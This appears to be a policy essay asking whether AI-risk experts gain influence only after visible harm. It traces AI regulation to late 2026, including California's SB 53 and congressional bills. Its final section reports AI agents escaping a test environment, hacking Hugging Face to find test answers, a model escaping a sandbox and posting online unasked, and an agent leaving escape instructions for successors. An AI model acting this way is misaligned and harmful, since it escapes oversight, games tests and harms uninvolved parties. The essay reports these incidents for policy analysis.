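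NASA's budget for the programme also grew both before and after the meteor. Annual spending rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. After Chelyabinsk the Obama administration asked Congress to double it to $40 million, which implies that it had already reached about $20 million. Spending therefore grew about fivefold before the meteor and doubled after it. NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but funding remained limited. Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* reports that four years after the meteor, European ministers had declined to fund a mission costing about €250 million to watch a test of deflecting an asteroid, and the American half of the project was still waiting for money. NASA carried out its half in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid.

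In this case, a distant demonstration and then an explosion that killed nobody took the place of harm. The response was also easier because asteroids have no industry to defend them and the survey's supporters requested a very small sum by federal standards. The case refutes the claim that experts gain influence only after harm. It fits quite well with the claim that they gain influence only after a visible event, because most of the money came only after something people could see.

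### The argument that AI threatens leaders personally

These dangers might be a poor guide to AI because officials could put off dealing with them without much fear for their own lives. In 2026 a writer on AI risk argued from this difference that experts do not need a warning shot. The writer claimed that most past reforms came after disasters because politicians were not the likely victims and acted only when public outcry forced them to. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people in power, so the writer argued that leaders who understood this would treat it as they treat a possible war with a rival state.

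One argument that experts can gain influence before a disaster uses nuclear weapons as its main precedent. Governments understood how destructive these weapons would be before anyone detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete disarmament. On this view, the obstacle with AI is that most people have not paid attention or have heard misleading accounts, and both problems can be fixed without anyone dying. Job losses might also create the political will to restrain AI, even without a loss-of-control incident.

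One reader replied that the argument depends too heavily on people reasoning their way to the conclusion. The reader argued that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change when something visceral happens, and that people find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. But the reader suggested that experts might not have to wait for a real disaster, because detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, short films or even a video game could also be visceral. A different reader agreed with the original argument and thought that public opinion could shift quickly.

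Some evidence supports the suggestion about fiction. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Four years later he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Much else had changed by then, including the Soviet leadership, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

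Personal danger to leaders does not seem to be enough to give experts influence before a disaster. An asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe would endanger presidents along with everyone else, yet NASA rejected its own committee's survey plan in 1995. The tiny risk in any one year can explain that. Pandemics are a harder case for the argument. They were much more likely than asteroid impacts, and experts had warned about them for decades, yet governments prepared poorly. Leaders were vulnerable too, and Britain's prime minister was in intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020.

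### What leaders did about nuclear weapons

The nuclear record supports the first half of the argument, because physicists gained influence before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt learned of the letter that October and set up a committee. Its first grant was only $6,000, and progress was slow until a British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt then backed a full effort, which cost about $2 billion. By the four signs of influence, few experts have gained so much before any harm.

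But Roosevelt responded by building the bomb, because he feared a German weapon and the obvious protection was to get one first. Scientists who asked for restraint had much less success. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project to avoid an arms race, and both refused. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago recommended demonstrating the bomb to the world before using it on a city, but the United States dropped it on Hiroshima that August without a demonstration.

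The disarmament proposals that followed came after two cities had been destroyed, so they aren't evidence of what leaders would have done without visible harm. Under the American plan of 1946, the United States would give up its bombs only after an international authority had control of dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, with no veto to protect violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons first, and either order would have left one side exposed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. That autumn a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, though other prominent physicists wanted one. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

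The first important limits on nuclear weapons came later, after a near miss. Talks on banning nuclear tests had gone on since 1958 without agreement. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and within ten months they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty ending tests in the atmosphere. Public alarm over radioactive fallout from tests also helped. Leaders who had known for years that a nuclear war could kill them acted once they had come close to one. Both sides still kept building warheads, and the world's stock did not peak until the mid-1980s.

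AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could help the argument for restraint. A bomb endangers its owner mainly because an enemy may strike back, so a country can believe that more bombs make it safer. An AI system that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it even if that country had no enemies. A leader convinced of this would have no reason to race to build one, and would have reason to want rivals to stop too.

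The hard part for AI experts is convincing the leader. Physicists agreed on the basic science of fission within months of its discovery, and in December 1942 they showed in Chicago that a chain reaction worked. AI researchers still disagree about how likely an uncontrollable system is and how soon anyone could build one. A president who hears both sides may dismiss that danger as speculative and worry more about a rival's lead, which he considers real. In that case, the nuclear precedent would favour building faster.

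## AI experts' influence from ChatGPT to mid-2026

AI researchers have tried to convince leaders of a danger that had not yet caused a catastrophe. Their influence rose quickly in 2023, fell in 2024 and 2025, and partly recovered in a few American states by the summer of 2026.

### AI policy before ChatGPT

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 strategic documents on AI that US federal bodies published between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and recorded the problems, solutions and events that officials mentioned. Almost all the events and statistics concerned economic growth or rivalry with other countries. Officials wrote a good deal about ethics in general terms, but they paid little attention to events in which AI had done social harm, and they often failed to turn ethical concerns into specific proposals.

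Some specialists already had access in this quiet period. Officials almost everywhere called for public participation, but most of their concrete recommendations gave the work to experts in industry or government. Much of that work involved research funding, defence, data access and training skilled workers, so it mainly suited experts who wanted AI to advance faster.

Public opinion did little to help people who were worried about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public wrote more about AI in general or its economic side, members of Congress tended to do the same soon afterwards, but this did not hold for ethics. Members of Congress raised ethical issues in about 28 percent of their messages and the public in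 about 5 percent, so lawmakers were not just repeating what voters told them. The method shows whose attention moved first, but it does not establish that one group influenced the other.

### ChatGPT as a focusing event

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release itself caused no obvious harm, but it met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, it gave people reason to imagine future harm, and officials learned what it could do when everyone else did, by trying it. The condition it fits least well is that the harm must fall on a definable area or community, because the people most alarmed by it feared for everyone.

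Researchers quickly used the attention that ChatGPT drew to AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

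Company heads visited the White House and Downing Street in May 2023, and in July Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee. In March the British government had published a white paper promising a light, "pro-innovation" approach. It changed course abruptly in June, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written a newspaper essay urging companies to slow down, in charge of a £100 million taskforce. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to a perceived crisis and to the idea that AI threatened humanity.

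Governments adopted some of the experts' proposals in autumn 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. His deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to Biden's concerns. Two days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. The American institute later hired Paul Christiano, who had written about warning shots in 2019, to lead its safety work.

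The two institutes had staff and money but no legal power, so companies could refuse to let them test a model. The European Union went further and adopted binding rules. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states were already drafting some when ChatGPT appeared, and in 2023 the negotiators made them much stricter, over objections from France, Germany and Italy. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's powers to fine them and, as a last resort, order them to withdraw a model were due to start in August 2026.

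In one year, AI experts gained on all four signs of influence without a disaster. This counts heavily against the harm version of the claim but fits the event version well. Hinton, Russell and others had warned of the risk at different times, Russell for years, but officials gave them access only after ChatGPT.

### The veto of California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the first serious American attempt to turn these warnings into binding law. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on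 infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. These were the greatest delegated powers, the fourth sign of influence, that AI safety experts had come close to winning in the United States.

Both chambers passed the bill in August, with support from Hinton and Bengio. OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it, arguing that it would drive companies away or slow innovation (Fortune, 2024). Other prominent researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, also opposed it, so officials heard experts on both sides.

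Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He gave other reasons:

- a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public false security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous;
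- the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and so put strict standards on even basic functions of a large system;
- regulation needed an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

The governor contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed that month on "specific, known risks". He said he would not wait for a catastrophe, but he was asking for evidence that is hard to gather before one. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, said experts thought catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Calvin called the veto a gamble with the public's safety.

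### Washington and Paris turn to competition

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Nothing had discredited Biden's advisers. In Kingdon's terms, the change came from the politics stream, in which an election can close a policy window regardless of the evidence.

That same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened the case for speed by releasing a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to build. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". As with Sputnik, most American politicians took the event to mean that their country might lose a race.

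The successor to the Bletchley summit opened in Paris three weeks later, renamed by its French hosts from a safety summit to an "action" summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Within days Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models, so the experts kept their posts and much of their access, but they lost attention and, in Washington, the rule they had helped to write.

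As in Downs's issue-attention cycle, the institutions created during the alarm outlasted it. So did a threshold the experts had proposed. Biden's order had used 10^26 operations to decide which models to cover, and the same figure reappeared in SB 1047 and then in three state laws.

### Three state laws without a catastrophe

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. As Löblová's work on health agencies would predict, experts did better once an official wanted their advice, and the official chose which experts to ask. The group published its final report in June 2025. By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as narrower than SB 1047 and as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Anthropic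 endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept some of his own provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026.

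Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
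|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2026 | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
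| New body or powers | Nine-member board | None over developers | Office that can make rules | None; existing agency receives reports |

SB 1047 would have limited what companies could build and release, while the three laws mostly make companies explain what they are doing. A developer in California must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, but it decides what the plan contains. Legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. The law made the practice compulsory and more uniform. Analysts at Brookings see the law as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation.

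The penalties shrank as well. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. But that fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, whereas under SB 53 a company can be fined for failing to publish a document. New York's negotiators cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. They also dropped the requirement to publish a safety plan before releasing a model. New York did gain a rule-making office in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so specialists there could make the law stricter later without a new vote.

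Newsom's stated reasons don't explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by their size and cost, but SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By then he had the expert analysis he had asked for. SB 53 was also much cheaper for companies to comply with, and at least one leading developer now supported it. Low compliance costs had also helped scientists win the American ban on CFCs in spray cans.

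State politicians did much to spread the idea. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic lawmakers from several states exchanged draft language and shared information about industry lobbying. Meanwhile, political groups funded to oppose strict regulation were spending record sums against state candidates who favoured it. Illinois Republicans nevertheless supported their state's bill, which the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* calls bipartisan. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market, which could make their rules the national standard by default. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar but had been unwilling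 (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

The event version explains the Illinois law more easily than SB 53. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a "regulatory winter" in 2025 that began to end partly because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Newsom signed SB 53 in the middle of that winter, 34 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the main new stimulus in California was a report he had commissioned. A supporter of the event version could trace SB 53 back to ChatGPT, but if an event can explain a law signed 34 months later, nearly any AI law will count as following one.

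### What SB 53 leaves unreported

SB 53 passed before a catastrophe, but its reporting rules depend heavily on harm. SB 1047 would have required companies to report certain incidents that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting without a user's request and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under SB 53, a loss of control or a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

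The July 2025 version was broader. It covered any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The committee also wanted annual audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut their models down. The final law includes none of these provisions. Legislators also narrowed whistleblower protection from employees and contractors in general to employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents.

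As a result, California's officials may not be officially told of many near misses, which are evidence of a danger that has not yet killed anyone. Companies do have to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these might mention near misses. But because the summaries are confidential, the public would not learn of a near miss reported this way at the same time as officials, so it could not become a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

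### Rules that followed identifiable victims

Rules about chatbots and fake sexual images followed harm to particular people. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida took his own life after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Three months later Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. It also lets families sue for damages.

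The sequence suggests that the harm did prompt this rule, and Garcia campaigned for the bill alongside Padilla. A second widely reported case, the death of a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, came too late to have inspired the bill but may have helped it through its final votes. New York had acted before California, putting a similar requirement in its budget that May.

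Sexual images are a second case. People had been using AI to make fake pornography of real women since at least 2017, and the AI Act of 2024 only required people to label such deepfakes. The Commission's proposal to amend the act, published in November 2025, contained no ban. Around the new year, users of X had xAI's chatbot Grok turn photographs of women and some children into sexualised images on a large scale. European legislators then added a ban to the amendments. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, and the ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December.

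Here too, harm prompted the rule. A few weeks of concentrated, highly visible abuse on one platform led to an EU ban, after eight years of scattered victims had not. The American Take It Down Act has a similar origin. Classmates circulated fake nude pictures of a 14-year-old Texan in October 2023, her family approached Senator Ted Cruz, and Congress passed the act in spring 2025 with only two votes against it in the House.

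| Rule | What came first | Time to enactment | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | Fake images of school pupils, October 2023 | 19 months | Publishing such images is a crime; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request |
| SB 243, California | A boy's death, February 2024 | 20 months | Suicide safeguards; families can sue |
| EU ban on sexual images | Grok images, around January 2026 | About 7 months | Outright prohibition |
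| SB 53, California | Expert warnings; first bill, February 2024 | 20 months from the first bill | Published plans; only the attorney general can sue |

The rules that followed harm to identifiable victims differ from SB 53 more clearly in strictness than in speed. SB 53 took about as long from Wiener's first bill as SB 243 took from the boy's death, and each passed within about nine months of its introduction. Counting from Wiener's first bill understates how long the experts waited, though, because they had been warning for years before anyone wrote one. The rules with identifiable victims include a criminal offence, a right to sue and a ban, while SB 53 mostly requires documents. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously but had passed no safety law for frontier AI by mid-2026. The EU amendments that banned the images also delayed the AI Act's broader duties for high-risk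 systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Identifiable victims also lowered the standard of proof. On a panel that Bracy reports on, Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute said that causes are hard to establish in private conversations between one person and a model. California legislated while lawyers were still disputing causation in the chatbot cases, whereas Newsom had asked for much firmer evidence before he would accept SB 1047. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University, on the same panel, pointed to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children", and fear for children probably explains part of the difference. The rules were also easier to write, because banning a tool that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls doesn't require a theory of future AI systems.

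It is less clear that experts gained influence from these cases, in which the most effective advocates were parents. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support for SB 243 because they thought legislators had weakened it. They preferred a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that the stricter bill might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. The deaths led to a law, but not the one many specialists on children wanted, as is usual after a disaster.

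### Two tests of persuasion without harm

Experts can also try to persuade officials individually, without a triggering event. Daniel Schiff and the political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators to invite them to a December webinar on AI policy. The London School of Economics published their account in 2024.

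The Schiffs randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, so each version went to roughly 1,200 offices. The versions contained a story about AI, expert information or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. Each of these three types came in two forms, one that stressed technological competition and one that stressed ethics. The Schiffs counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better.

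Random assignment makes this unusually clean evidence that experts can get officials' attention in a quiet year, and that a good story about a danger can attract as much attention as data. But the percentages are relative to the response to the control emails, so they don't show that a large share of legislators engaged. Clicking a link also doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a law. The emails offered information about AI policy in general, and a warning about extinction might have drawn more or less engagement.

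Staff from ControlAI, a London campaign group, meet British lawmakers in person, explain the risk that AI systems beyond human control could cause human extinction, and ask them to back a public statement. By the group's count, they briefed more than 70 members of the UK and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025, and more than 140 by around the end of 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

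If those figures are right, the response was remarkable for a subject that sounds like science fiction, and most of it came before any serious loss-of-control incident had reached the news. But the figures can't show how often the briefings persuaded lawmakers, because ControlAI had no comparison group, the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than their colleagues, and some of the signatories may not have had a briefing. Signing also carries little political risk for a backbencher. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but by mid-2026 its government had still not introduced a bill.

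## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed three similar cases, and Meta disclosed another in early August.

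The breach was the first real test of the claim that AI experts gain influence only after something goes wrong. It was a loss-of-control incident, because OpenAI had neither authorised it nor stopped it in time. It also met most of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event, since it was sudden and rare, it suggested that much greater harm was possible, and officials and the public learned of it at nearly the same time. ChatGPT's release had met most of those conditions too, but it mainly showed what AI could do, whereas the breach showed AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, which experts had warned about for years. Nobody has reported any injuries from the breach, so under the harm version of the claim it should change little, while under the event version officials should at least start listening.

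### Earlier signals that drew little response

Digital Spirits' early August newsletter post, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, points out that little about the July breach was new. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful cyberattacks. The story made front pages, but Washington's biggest response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the subject had left the news.

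Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of taxpayers and domestic violence victims.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from an isolated test environment. A tester had told it to try, but it then posted on public web pages without being asked. News of JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker, followed on 1 July. According to the security firm Sysdig, it was the first on record to have AI run its attacks from start to finish.

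Officials paid attention to some of this. By many accounts, Mythos greatly increased the Trump administration's interest in the security risks of frontier AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). July did differ from the months before it, but by less than Digital Spirits suggests.

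| Signal | Outside victims | Human attacker | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, a state group | Anthropic |
| Mexican agencies, from December 2025 | Nine agencies | Yes | Small security firms |
| Mythos escape, April 2026 | None | No | Anthropic, in a 244-page technical document |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, still at large | A security firm |
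| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face and others | No | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The harm version fits the five incidents poorly. The Mexican hack appears to have done the most damage but drew almost no reaction in Washington. That may be partly because it happened abroad, but most of the harm from thalidomide also happened abroad, and Washington did respond to that.

### Why the July breach was different

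Digital Spirits suggests first that an AI system escaping and hacking a company makes a good story, whereas AI specialists tend to show officials charts of rising capabilities. That may explain why the breach had more effect than the charts, but not why it had more effect than Mythos's escape. According to the newsletter Attack Surface AI, Mythos reported its escape by emailing the researcher in charge, who was on a lunch break. That is also a good story, but few people outside the field heard it.

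The post also suggests that the messenger mattered. OpenAI and Anthropic stressed that the summer's incidents were serious, while the Mythos escape was described deep in a long document and only specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. But Anthropic had also announced the espionage campaign, which received plenty of coverage, and officials did very little. An authoritative messenger may help an event reach officials, but the November case shows that it isn't enough.

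Two companies disclosed the July incident, and neither had much to gain from doing so. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, after going to law enforcement and before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the models were its own. Attack Surface AI argues that this makes the incident hard to dismiss as hype. A company that wanted to advertise a powerful model would be unlikely to invent a break-in by it, and would find it easier to sell a model that obeyed a criminal than one that ignored its testers.

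Clear attribution is the explanation that best fits the five cases. After the espionage campaign, the Mexican hack and JadePuffer, officials could blame human attackers and treat AI as a better tool for an old crime. The Mythos case had no outside victim. The July case was the only one in which AI agents chose an uninvolved victim on their own, which the developer confirmed. Attack Surface AI knew of no earlier verified case.

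On 16 November Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had built agents that found and exploited software weaknesses without human help, in what was probably the first fully automated criminal cyberattack. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Politico. Three days later, members of the House of Representatives launched a caucus on AI safety. Their announcement cited the July breach and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons but did not mention Google's report. This is weak evidence that attacks with human culprits alarm legislators less, since the members may have written the announcement before Google spoke.

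The speed of disclosure may also have mattered. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median company took 70 days to disclose an incident, and only 12 percent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. The Hugging Face intrusion was under way on 11 July, and ten days later the public knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. A 70-day delay would have pushed the news to 19 September, after the House had left Washington to campaign.

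Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the July breach differed from the others in several ways at once. It also came only three weeks after JadePuffer and three months after the Mythos disclosures. In the threshold model, recent warnings add to the effect of an event, so the earlier warnings may have added to the breach's effect even though none was enough alone.

### The first wave, July and August

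Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) ties the first directly to the incident. That bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

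The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released in June. As with the drug law of 1962, a proposal was already in the policy stream before the event.

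The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems a company offers to others. The July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Attack Surface AI adds that OpenAI had never meant to release the model, so it probably would not have gone through pre-launch checks. Unless Congress changed those definitions, the bill would fail Birkland's test of whether a government has learned from an event.

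At the end of July, Gibson (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent hit at least four targets* that OpenAI had acknowledged its agents had compromised at least four systems. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general separately called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Their letter cited reports that OpenAI had seen warning signs before the breach, including an agent that left instructions for later versions of itself on how to get out.

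On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, published their investigations alongside OpenAI's report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently more to understand how the test was scored than to steal the answers. The attorneys general had the legal power to demand records, whereas METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

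### September: a letter, an accord and a stalled Senate

The incidents drew renewed attention in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the breach and the risks of AI. Ten representatives, three of them Republicans, wrote to the leaders of the House on 15 September. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their request to respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The representatives argued that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to report, since OpenAI had taken roughly a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

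The House then left a day early for a recess that lasted until the elections. Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor. Baumgartner, Breunig and their colleagues would expect bills to stop at that point, because friction increases at the later stages of the policy process.

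The Senate did no better. Before the recess, Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would ask the full Senate to pass a kill-switch bill without a vote. Companies rather than the government would have controlled the switch, and Kennedy thought nothing broader could pass before the elections. On 29 September, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said their talks on a bipartisan bill were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

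The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess their systems. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The two governments described their talks differently, and neither accepted a legal duty to report anything.

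| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced | Proposals |
| 3 August | Letters to OpenAI from House subcommittee leaders and 15 attorneys general | Demands for information |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood investigations | Voluntary cooperation by OpenAI |
| Early September | Senator Hawley's investigation | Congressional inquiry |
| 15 September | "Warning shots" letter from ten representatives | Request |
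| 25 September | US-China channel on AI incidents | Diplomatic promise |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary promise |
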